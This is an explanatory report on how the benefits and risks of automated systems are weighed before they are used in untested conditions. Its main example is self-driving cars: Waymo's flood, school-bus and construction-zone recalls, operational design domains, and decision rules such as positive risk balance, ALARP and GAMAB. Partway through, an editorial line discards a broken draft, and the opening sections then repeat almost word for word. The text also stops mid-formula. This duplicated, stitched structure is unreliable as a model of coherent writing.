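# Relying on intelligent machines in untested conditions: how benefits and risks are weighed before deployment, with self-driving cars as the main example

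## What it means to rely on a machine outside its tested conditions

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle, without human supervision, under stated conditions. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, uses such systems to run thousands of taxis in large US cities. On 20 April 2026, one of these taxis, with nobody aboard, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving.

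Waymo gave that account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo's own data over 170 million driverless miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) indicate that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That good average is consistent with the defect, because most of those miles were on ordinary streets and reveal very little about what happens at the edge of deep water. What must a regulator, a company or a passenger know before depending on such a machine where nobody has tested it?

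The question applies to other machines besides cars. A hospital may use a diagnostic program on patients unlike those it was tested on, and a forecaster may run a weather model through an unprecedented heatwave. Self-driving cars are the easiest case to study because they have the largest public record of both good average performance and failures in unusual conditions.

### The operational design domain

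Every automated driving system on sale today is designed for a limited range of roads, places, weather, speeds and times, which engineers call its operational design domain. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vocabulary for the field published by the engineering body SAE International. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

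The manufacturer sets the limits of the domain, and in California it must also declare them before the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants a permit for commercial use. The list that the California DMV (2026) published in November limits Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system to daytime driving at up to 40 mph on certain freeways and highways. It excludes flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust or fog. Nuro, a maker of driverless vehicles, may operate in two counties at any hour, but only at 25 to 35 mph and in fair weather, which includes light rain and moderate fog. Waymo's entry in the California DMV's *autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025) was far broader, allowing all hours, all speeds and "All rain, fog, and other conditions". That entry applied to California, so it does not show which conditions Waymo had approved for Texas.

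A system is within its operating domain only when every condition is within its limit at the same time. Drive Pilot is outside its domain on a flooded road, even at noon on a permitted freeway at 35 mph. The manufacturer chooses these limits, for business as well as technical reasons, as SAE International notes, and can change them quickly. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. It was still developing a final remedy, so as far as the filing shows, the cars became no better at dealing with deep water that day.

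### Three kinds of untested condition

An untested condition is any situation that testing did not cover. If a maker has not approved its car for snow, then snow is a known condition outside the car's operating domain. Testing needs to show whether the system refuses to start a trip in snow, whether it recognises snow that begins mid-trip, and what it does then, although nobody needs to show that the car can drive in snow.

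The operating limits listed on a permit are harder to test than they look. SAE International gives the example of a highway driving system that requires visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system keeps driving with the help of a digital map and the position of the car ahead. If they stay obscured for longer, it prompts the human to take over. The limit lies somewhere between these two cases, and the system has to determine on the road when it has reached it.

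A system can mishandle a known condition inside its domain, such as a school bus with its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Testing works best on failures like this, because anyone who designs a car for American streets expects it to meet school buses, and testers know what to stage.

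A system can also meet conditions that nobody listed. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI*, accept that developers cannot foresee every situation a system will meet in its lifetime, and their invented case study shows that an unlisted situation can be ordinary. An automated car drives along a straight city street past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The domain includes straight streets, parked vehicles and pedestrians, but the specification does not list this combination of them and has no entry for an occluded area, a space hidden from the sensors where somebody may be standing. The car therefore follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake.

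A flooded road can therefore be inside one car's domain and outside another's. Drive Pilot's domain explicitly excludes flooded highways, while Waymo's California entry, read literally, included them. SAE International had already listed flooded roads in 2021, along with white-out snowstorms and glare ice, as conditions that even a system with no domain limits might be unable to handle, and said the car should pull over and wait. Since the San Antonio car detected the water and drove on, its failure looks most like the school-bus failure, in which the car also mishandled a known condition.

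Waymo's interim remedy moved some floods outside the domain, but a remedy that relies on weather and maps has an obvious gap. A burst water main can flood a street under a clear sky. Reporters in Atlanta asked about a case like that after cars got stuck there in May, and according to 

The draft above breaks off at a malformed source marker, so please discard it. The complete section follows.

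## What it means to rely on a machine outside its tested conditions

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving under stated conditions, without human supervision. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs thousands of taxis with such systems in large US cities. On 20 April 2026, one of these taxis, with nobody aboard, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going.

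Waymo gave that account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company's average record is good. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo's own data over 170 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That record is compatible with the recall because the miles were mostly driven on ordinary streets, and we can learn very little from them about what happens at the edge of deep water. What, then, must a regulator, a company or a passenger know before depending on such a machine where nobody has tested it?

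Machines other than cars are also used outside the conditions they were tested in. A hospital may use a diagnostic program on patients unlike those in its trials, and a forecaster may use a weather model to predict an unprecedented heatwave. Self-driving cars are the easiest example to study because they have the largest public record of both good average performance and failures in unusual conditions.

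### The operational design domain

Engineers normally design an automated driving system to work in a limited set of roads, places, weather, speeds and times, which they call its operational design domain. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vocabulary published by the engineering body SAE International. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

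The manufacturer defines the domain, meaning the conditions in which its system is designed to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to identify that domain before it grants a permit for commercial use. The list that the California DMV (2026) published in November limits Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz system, to daytime, to 40 mph and to certain freeways and highways. It excludes flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust or fog. Nuro, a maker of driverless vehicles, may operate in two counties at any hour, but only at 25 to 35 mph and in fair weather, which includes light rain and moderate fog. Waymo's entry in the California DMV's *autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025) was far broader, allowing all hours, all speeds and "All rain, fog, and other conditions". That entry applied to California, so it does not show what Waymo had approved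 for Texas.

A system has a single domain, and every variable must be within its limit at the same time. Drive Pilot is outside its domain on a flooded road, even at noon on a permitted freeway at 35 mph. The manufacturer chooses the limits, and SAE International notes that it may do so for business as well as technical reasons. The limits can also change quickly. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a car might encounter a flooded high-speed road. It was still developing a final remedy, so as far as the filing shows, the cars became no better at handling deep water that day.

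### Three kinds of untested condition

An untested condition is any situation that testing did not cover. If a car's maker has not approved it for snow, then snow is a known condition outside the car's approved domain. Testers need to check whether the system refuses to start a trip in snow, whether it recognises snow that begins mid-trip, and what it does then. They do not need to show that the car can drive in snow.

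The boundaries of a system's operating conditions are harder to test than they appear on a permit. SAE International gives the example of a highway system that requires visible lane lines. The system keeps driving over a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or the position of the car ahead. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it prompts the human to take over. The limit lies somewhere between these two cases, and the system itself has to determine on the road when it has reached it.

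A system can mishandle a known condition inside its domain, such as a school bus with its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Testing works best for failures of this sort, because anyone designing a car for American streets expects school buses, so testers know what to stage.

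A system can also meet conditions that nobody listed. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI*, accept that developers cannot foresee every situation a system will meet in its lifetime, and they invent a case in which the unlisted situation is an ordinary one. An automated car drives along a straight city street past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The specification covers straight streets, parked vehicles and pedestrians, but not the combination that creates an occluded area, a space hidden from the sensors in which somebody may be standing. The car therefore follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake.

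A flooded road can therefore be inside one car's domain and outside another's. Drive Pilot's domain explicitly excludes flooded highways, while Waymo's California entry, read literally, included them. SAE International had already listed flooded roads in 2021, along with white-out snowstorms and glare ice, as conditions that could defeat even a system with no domain limits, and said the car should pull over and wait. The San Antonio car detected the water and drove on, so its failure looks most like the school-bus failure, since both involved mishandling a known condition.

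Waymo's interim remedy moved some floods outside the domain, but because it relies on weather and maps, it could miss a street flooded by a burst water main under a clear sky. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo did not answer a question about that case.

### Why learned systems can fail abruptly

Automated driving systems rely heavily on models that learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow rules a programmer wrote. These models are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a system and the data it encounters in use.

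Training adjusts a model's parameters until its average error over a large collection of examples is small. That average is $\sum_i p_i e_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of examples of type $i$ and $e_i$ is the error rate on them. If deep standing water makes up one example in 100,000, a model that gets all of those examples wrong has an average error only 0.001 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that gets them all right. Training barely penalises the difference, and a test that draws on the same collection will barely show it. If deep water never appears, $p_i$ is zero, and the model's behaviour there depends on what carries over from other scenes.

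The failure can be sudden because these models are highly nonlinear. Nolte and colleagues point out that this is a strength, since it lets the models approximate very complicated relations, but it also means that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. Driving software then has to turn graded estimates into actions. If it stops for water deeper than, say, 15 centimetres, a reflection that shifts the depth estimate from 16 to 14 will make the car drive on instead of stopping.

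The model may also give no sign that anything is unusual. A common design for sorting images into a fixed list of labels computes a score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The shares look like probabilities, but none of them stands for "something else". With two labels, "wet road" and "deep water", a score gap of 5 in favour of "wet road" gives that label 99.3%. The gap can keep growing as an image moves away from the training examples, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The system can therefore assign high confidence to a label even when the scene resembles nothing in the training data. Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar input, but they can only test it on the kinds of unfamiliarity they have thought of.

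A machine also cannot follow a rule about a condition it fails to recognise, such as an instruction to keep out of construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive at speed. One cause was that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and another was that it failed to recognise the zone.

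Nolte and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of an open world affects any automated driving system, however engineers build it. The missing entry for occluded areas, for example, would cause problems even for a program made entirely of hand-written rules. Learned models add opacity, because engineers cannot tell from a model's parameters how it will treat a scene they forgot to test.

### Whom each level of automation relies on

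SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because they differ in who or what must respond when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must recognise a limit | Who brings the car to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Human driver | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |

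A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must respond to a request from the system or to an evident vehicle failure, such as a blown tyre. A flood that the system does not recognise triggers no request and is not a vehicle failure, so the design relies on a human as backup but has no way to alert that human in conditions that nobody listed in advance.

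A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does not rely on anyone in the car to take over, so the passengers can be asleep. If the system cannot continue, it must carry out its own fallback, such as stopping on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. A remote worker may still advise it, for example that the object in its lane is an empty bag.

These levels describe roles, so a high number is not evidence of good performance. A Level 3 user who has dozed off is still, by definition, the car's backup. The manufacturer assigns the level to state its design intent, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it.

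### Risk, and uncertainty about risk

Risk in the engineering sense is probability times severity, summed over conditions. For a car it helps to split the probability in two:

$$R = \sum_i f_i \, q_i \, s_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the car meets condition $i$ per million miles, $q_i$ is the chance that it comes to harm there, and $s_i$ is how bad the harm is.

In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car causes 1 unit of harm per million miles of ordinary driving, and human drivers cause 3. In a flood, a trip ends in harm half the time with the machine driving and one time in twenty with a human driving, and the harm is 10 units in either case. Which of them causes less harm overall depends on how often cars encounter floods.

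| Floods met per million miles | Machine's risk | Human drivers' risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 3.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

The machine is safer if floods occur less than about 0.44 times per million miles, and more dangerous if they occur more often. Each row gives a risk, and uncertainty is not knowing which row describes the real world. Better engineering lowers the risk, while better evidence narrows the choice of rows and may show that the risk was higher than anyone thought. Leaving a condition out of the sum amounts to setting its risk at zero.

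Some authorities do not separate risk from uncertainty. Nolte and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. They conclude that some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is unavoidable because no amount of work can remove the uncertainty of the open world. The car industry's functional safety standard accordingly requires the absence of unreasonable risk, and it defines "unreasonable" in terms of the relevant society's moral concepts.

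### What a risk-benefit analysis needs

An analysis of whether to use the machine must consider the alternative to using it, the benefits, the harms, who bears the harms, how certain the estimates are, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

Whether relying on a machine does more good than harm can depend on the alternative, so the alternative is identified first. A driverless taxi in a storm might replace a tired human driver, a bus, or a trip that the passenger would have put off until the rain stopped. If the passenger would have stayed at home, all of the taxi's risk is extra. Another alternative is to use the same machine in a narrower range of conditions, as Waymo chose to do after San Antonio.

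The benefits include avoided crashes and trips for people who cannot drive. Most of them come in ordinary conditions, so an analyst has to count them over the same exposure (amount of use, usually in miles) as the rare harms. Those harms go beyond collisions. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that cars unable to get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Stopping protects the passenger, but it can block the vehicles behind, which may include an ambulance.

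A machine has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Even then, it can produce a risk transfer, in which some group, such as pedestrians or road workers, faces more harm than before. The added harm may fall on people who, unlike passengers, did not choose to use the machine, such as children getting off a school bus.

Confidence in the estimates depends on who produced them and how wide the plausible range is. Shared software widens that range because a whole fleet can repeat the same misjudgement wherever there is a flood, whereas thousands of human drivers would make different ones. On NHTSA's form for the flood recall, the estimated share of the 3,791 affected vehicles with the defect is 100%.

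However, central control makes the decision easier to reverse. Waymo owns all of those vehicles and applied its interim restrictions to all of them on the day of the incident. A recall can't undo an injury, so the power to withdraw a fleet is most useful when the first failure is mild, as it was with the empty car in San Antonio.

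## Rules for deciding whether the benefits justify the risk

An invented example, similar to the one about floods, makes the decision rules easier to compare. An automated car drives 98% of its miles in ordinary conditions and 2% in a rare one, say freeway road works at night. To keep the arithmetic simple, human drivers have a risk of 1 in both. The car's risk is 0.05 in ordinary conditions and 10 at road works. If $p$ is the share of miles at road works, the car's overall risk is

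$$R = 0.05(1-p) + 10p$$

If road works make up 2% of the car's miles, its average harm is 0.249, about a quarter of the human figure, even though it is ten times worse than a human at road works and does 80% of its harm there. Its average stays lower than the human one until road works make up about 9.5% of its miles.

The operator can also keep the car away from road works, so there are more than two options.

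| Option | Harm on ordinary miles | Harm at road works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans drive everywhere | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| The car drives everywhere | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.249 |
| The car drives, but humans drive at road works | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.069 |
| The car drives, and nobody travels through road works | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |

Both restricted options assume that the car can tell when it is approaching road works, and Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones gives some reason to doubt that it can. If the car misses one site in ten, the total for the option where humans drive at road works rises from 0.069 to 0.087.

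Most of the rules below favour some restriction. They disagree about whether an operator who lets the car drive everywhere has done anything wrong.

### Expected net benefit

To apply this rule, an analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Deaths, injuries, blocked streets, the price of the cars, and trips for people who cannot drive all go into the same total, so the analyst has to express them in one unit, usually money.

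The best reason for doing this is that it takes every kind of benefit into account. An analyst who counts only crashes treats a blind passenger's new ability to travel alone as worthless. In the example, letting the car drive everywhere avoids 0.751 units of harm compared with human driving, and leaving road works to humans avoids another 0.18. Under this rule, the restriction is worthwhile only if the lost trips, delays and extra drivers it leads to add up to less than 0.18 units.

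That would be hard to defend to a road worker, because the sum leaves out who suffers the harm. It can even favour a car that is more dangerous than human drivers. If the car's risk is 1.2 and the new trips are worth 0.3, the result is still positive. The rule also needs a probability for every condition, and nobody has one for unforeseen conditions.

### Positive risk balance

A positive risk balance requires the machine to cause less harm than human drivers. Only harm counts, so extra convenience cannot make up for extra deaths. The requirement became prominent through the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a fourteen-member panel appointed by the German transport minister. Under the commission's second rule, the state can justify licensing an automated system only if the system promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. Under its third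 rule, technically unavoidable residual risks are no obstacle if the balance is fundamentally positive. In 2020 the same idea appeared in the work of a European Commission expert group and in ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization.

The argument for the rule is that a regulator who refuses a machine with a positive balance leaves people with a more dangerous driver. The invented car passes at 0.249, and the second rule does not require its operator to avoid road works. But under the Ethics Commission's fifth rule, engineers should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and one of the listed methods is to limit a system to traffic environments that it can control. People who quote only the phrase "positive risk balance" are therefore using a weaker standard than the report that made it popular.

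A regulator also has to decide which human drivers to use as the benchmark. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the fatality rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A machine that drives mainly on the safest roads can beat the state-wide average without driving better than the humans around it. The age of the cars, the weather and the share of drunk drivers also affect the comparison. If the benchmark is a sober driver in a new car with a risk of 0.2, the hypothetical car, with a risk of 0.249, no longer has a positive balance.

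Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, describe another trap, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose the average car has a risk of 1, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has a risk of 0.8 when a human drives it and 0.9 when the computer does. The maker can truthfully claim a 10% improvement on the average car, even though the new car is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a human. They cite an analysis of early adopters of one driver-assistance feature, which estimated that their crash rate, after adjustment, was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Those cars still did much better than the US fleet as a whole.

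### GAMAB

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. Unlike a positive risk balance, this rule can require comparison with another machine. If a rival's driverless taxis already operate with a risk of 0.069, the invented car, with a risk of 0.249, fails the rule even though it is four times safer than human drivers.

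GAMAB prevents safety from declining when a new product replaces an old one, and the required standard rises as better systems enter service. However, because the rule compares overall safety, good results on ordinary roads can make up for bad results at road works, as they can under a positive risk balance. The rule is also hard to apply to the first machine of its kind, because someone has to decide which existing system is comparable. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that automated cars that are only as safe as human-driven ones would still be more dangerous per passenger-mile than public transport. A city that treats its buses as the existing system could therefore reject a self-driving taxi fleet that another city would accept.

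### ALARP

In Britain, the usual rule is that whoever creates a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They have to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators generally also set an upper limit, above which no benefit can justify the risk.

The advantage of ALARP is that it requires operators to make cheap safety improvements even when the average risk is already low. If the operator of the invented car leaves road works to human drivers, it gives up 2% of the car's miles and removes 72% of the total risk. To justify letting the car drive through road works anyway, the operator would have to show that avoiding them costs grossly more than the harm this would prevent. That seems unlikely for a taxi company that can send a human driver instead.

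ALARP depends heavily on the estimated cost of reducing a risk, and that estimate often comes from the company that would have to pay. Engineers also cannot reduce a risk that nobody has identified, so the rule works better for known hazards, such as road works, than for unforeseen ones. And because the rule does not compare the car with human drivers, it could allow a car that is more dangerous than they are, as long as its risk is under the upper limit and improving it would be expensive enough.

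### Absence of unreasonable risk

The main car safety standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (*Risk Management Core*, 2024) point out that nobody has specified what level of risk is reasonable for an automated driving system. Under ISO 26262, the standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, engineers grade each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. The grade determines which precautions the engineers must take. The standard does not state how much each precaution reduces the risk, or how much risk may remain.

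With driver assistance, a human can overrule the system, so the human's driving ability serves as the reference for accepted risk. From Level 3 automation upwards, that reference is missing. A 2022 European Union regulation leaves the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria.

According to Koopman and Widen, the factors US regulators consider include the usefulness of the product, people's exposure to the risk, the severity and likelihood of the harm, the state of the art, and whether a safer design is feasible. Regulators mostly apply these to one feature at a time, through recalls. This makes the rule especially useful in untested conditions, because a regulator can act on a specific failure without first working out whether the whole vehicle is better than a human. The regulator would treat the invented car's behaviour at road works as a defect and require a remedy, whatever the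 car did elsewhere.

The same focus on specific defects misses risk that is spread across all conditions. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Everywhere in the city, the cars misjudge hazards slightly more often than mature drivers do, but they have no particular fault to recall. The roads become more dangerous, and a regulator who looks only for defects has no grounds to act. In the terms of the example, a car with a risk of 1.3 in every condition could pass this test but fail a positive risk balance by a wide margin.

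### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the harm could be grave and nobody can credibly estimate its probability. Under its moderate form, people should not delay protective measures just because they lack proof of harm. Under its strict form, whoever wants to release the machine must first show that it is safe. A related rule from decision theory, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

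Suppose we know only that between 2% and 12% of the invented car's miles will be at road works. The car's overall risk is then between 0.249 and 1.244. If the only choice is between using the car everywhere and having humans drive everywhere, maximin rules out the car, because its worst-case risk of 1.244 is higher than the human risk of 1. If humans can drive at road works, the worst-case risk is 0.164, and maximin favours the car with that restriction.

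The case for precaution is strongest when many machines can fail together. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that turns off traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a faulty software update, each of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent events will not account for these shared failures.

But keeping the present system is also risky. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and a regulator who applies precaution only to the new machine ignores those deaths. Strict precaution can also be impossible to satisfy, because some evidence about rare failures comes only from use. Precaution is easier to defend as a reason to start small and keep the decision reversible than as a reason to refuse deployment altogether.

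### PrOACT-URL, a procedure from drug assessment

An analyst who has chosen a rule still needs a way to set out the evidence. Engineers at BMW have adapted PrOACT-URL, a procedure named after the initials of its eight steps. It came out of a research project on medicines that the European Medicines Agency funded. The engineers chose it because drug regulators, too, have limited data before approval and rely on reports of rare harms afterwards. They also wanted a method that did not put a price on injuries, as the usual form of expected net benefit does.

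| Step | What the assessor does for an automated car |
|---|---|
| Problem | Describes the system, its operational design domain, the crashes it could influence and the people it affects |
| Objectives | States the good and bad effects to consider and sets a safety target |
| Alternatives | Describes the same traffic without the system |
| Consequences | Estimates crashes with and without the system |
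| Trade-offs | Weighs the good effects against the bad ones |
| Uncertainty | Reports how far weak data or models could change the balance |
| Risk tolerance | Decides how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Linked decisions | Compares the decision with earlier ones and considers what precedent it sets |

The manufacturer carries out the first six steps and gives the results to the licensing authority, which decides how much risk to tolerate and makes related decisions. The BMW engineers also added a post-release step, in which the manufacturer monitors the cars in use and revises the assessment.

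They illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical Level 3 system for German motorways. It drives at up to 130 km/h, does not change lanes, and brakes to a stop in its lane if the human fails to take over. In describing the problem, the assessor has to decide which human crashes belong in the benchmark. A crash at 180 km/h is outside the system's domain, but it still counts because a car that never exceeds 130 km/h would have prevented it.

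A safety target based on human driving is hard to set because the human record changes from year to year. Passenger cars on German motorways covered between 591 million and 782 million kilometres per fatal crash, depending on the year. A company that based its target on a bad year could release a less safe car than one that used a good year. The engineers therefore average five years and set the target two standard deviations above the average. They recommend a further safety factor to allow for guesses made during design, and note that drug assessors use a factor of ten when data on dosage are poor.

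To compare the alternatives and their consequences, the engineers simulated the same traffic with a human driver and with the system. Crashes fell in most kinds of conflict, such as when the car ahead braked, but rose when the system stopped in its lane and nobody took over. After weighting each kind of conflict by how often it occurs, the engineers calculated 31.8% fewer crashes overall. They suggest that a company committee weigh such results, with members from several departments so that no single team decides. The assessor then has to report how accurate the crash data and the simulation are, and how much the benefit shrinks when their uncertainty is included.

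The procedure makes the bad condition visible, which a single average does not. However, the alternatives step in the BMW version compares the system only with having no system. In the invented example, the better choices were to use the car with a restriction, and an assessor making only that comparison would never consider them. The consequences step also covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate. At the risk tolerance step, the authority still needs a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

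### The case for more than a net figure

Koopman and Widen think a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They add five criteria: the machine should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups, not drive negligently, conform to industry safety standards, meet regulatory requirements for each behaviour separately, and satisfy ethical and equity concerns.

Risk transfer is the criterion most directly at odds with the use of averages. Suppose that all the harm at road works in the invented example falls on road workers. Their harm rises from 0.02 units under human driving to 0.2 with the car driving everywhere, while harm to everyone else falls from 0.98 to 0.049. Total harm falls by three quarters because other people gain far more than the road workers lose.

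Koopman makes the same point with a deliberately extreme hypothetical in which US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children in school-zone crosswalks, each killed by a speeding automated car that had just run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but if it would be unacceptable, the number of deaths cannot be the only thing that matters. In a less extreme version, pedestrian deaths triple from about 7,500 a year while the passengers of automated taxis face no risk. Total deaths would fall by almost half, but the remaining deaths would be among people who could not afford the taxis.

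In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, European advisers Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if overall harm falls. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, the report also suggests that cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

An argument from the Ethics Commission helps explain why averages are persuasive in some cases and not in others. The Commission thought that software that minimises casualties in an unavoidable crash could be justifiable if it lowered every road user's risk equally. It compared such software to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree to the software in advance. The same argument supports releasing a car that is safer for everybody, but not the invented car at road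 works, because the road workers already know that they will be the ones at risk.

Any machine that fails differently from humans will be worse for somebody, so an analyst who divides road users finely enough will find a group whose risk has gone up. The criterion's supporters do not fully resolve this problem. Koopman limits the criterion to a substantive increase for an identifiable group, which helps, but someone still has to decide which groups count and how large an increase is substantive.

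The negligence criterion concerns how the machine drives in each case. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps. A human driver who did this could not use a good driving record as a defense, because courts decide guilt on the facts of the case. Koopman and Widen argue that even having saved 1,000 lives would not excuse a homicide. They want the manufacturer to be held to the same standard for the computer's driving.

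Legal fault is not enough to measure safety, however. Koopman and Widen discuss a driverless taxi that turned left across the path of a speeding car because it predicted that the other car would turn off. When the other car kept going, the taxi stopped in its lane and the two collided. The company put more of the blame on the speeding driver, but a careful driver would have waited. A fleet that often brakes for no visible reason might have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers and be blamed for none of them. Koopman and Widen therefore want a machine to beat the human benchmark both in the crashes it causes and in all the crashes it is in.

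Koopman and Widen argue for industry standards because there are too few crashes to measure before release, so evidence that engineers looked systematically for hazards is one of the few things a regulator can check. They say that US rules have never required carmakers to follow the industry's own consensus standards. But compliance is weak evidence of how a system will handle unforeseen conditions, and Salem and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee the absence of unreasonable risk, particularly for systems in complex environments.

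The regulatory criterion applies ALARP (risk "as low as reasonably practicable") or the absence of unreasonable risk to each behaviour separately, so that good results on ordinary roads cannot hide a failure at road works. The equity criterion is broader and covers, for example, whether a company may test prototypes in poor neighbourhoods, where injured residents would probably receive less compensation. It also covers attempts to blame a nearby human, such as a test driver who had little chance of staying alert. Researchers call a person blamed in this way a moral crumple zone.

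Koopman proposes a minimum threshold for each of these concerns, so that a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. He rejects giving each concern a weight and adding them up, asking how many passenger deaths one pedestrian death should equal and how many red lights a company could run in return for saving one passenger. Under his thresholds, the invented car fails as long as it drives itself through road works. It could pass if human drivers took over there and it met the other thresholds.

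### The cost of extra criteria

Critics of this approach reply that every additional criterion can delay a machine that would save lives, and that a company should release its cars as soon as they reduce total harm. If the hypothetical car took over 1% of US driving and deaths were proportional to its overall risk, it would prevent about 300 deaths a year. A regulator who holds it back for two years over an unresolved question about equity has to weigh that question against roughly 600 deaths. The report later discusses models of this trade-off in more detail.

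The Ethics Commission gave this argument some support. Its sixth rule states that introducing highly automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if they can reduce harm. The list of key findings published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, goes further and calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The Commission's original "may be" leaves room for other conditions, such as its rule about preventing avoidable accidents.

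Koopman agrees that once a machine is no worse than human drivers, nobody should hold it back merely to improve its average safety further. He also concedes that his thresholds might save somewhat fewer lives at first. His main justification is that the public will turn against a technology that repeatedly harms children or blocks fire engines, whatever its average safety. Someone who cares only about total deaths could accept that prediction as a reason for the thresholds, because a backlash that stops deployment would also lead to deaths. The claim that road workers are entitled not to face ten times the risk for other people's benefit is a moral one, and it doesn't depend on how the public reacts.

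There is a similar disagreement about extra trips. Koopman wants automated cars not to increase deaths per head of population, but cheap taxis could increase them by encouraging people to travel more. If each mile became 20% safer and people drove 30% more miles, deaths would rise by 4%. A commenter on his essay objected that the extra trips also have value. The commenter wrote that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but that society would not and should not accept it.

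How long a criterion delays release depends on what the operator must do to meet it. If the hypothetical car can recognise road works reliably, the operator can leave them to human drivers and release the car immediately for the other 98% of its miles. Requiring proof about fatal crashes would cause a much longer delay, since Koopman and Widen expect that proof to take hundreds of millions of miles. Meanwhile, people would keep driving themselves in ordinary conditions, where the car is twenty times safer.

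## What statistics can establish about rare failures

Koopman and Widen expect a proof about fatal crashes to take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. That figure comes from a short calculation, which gives far fewer miles for a common outcome, such as an injury, and far more for a question about one rare condition.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The number of fatal crashes in $m$ miles then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly $k$ events is

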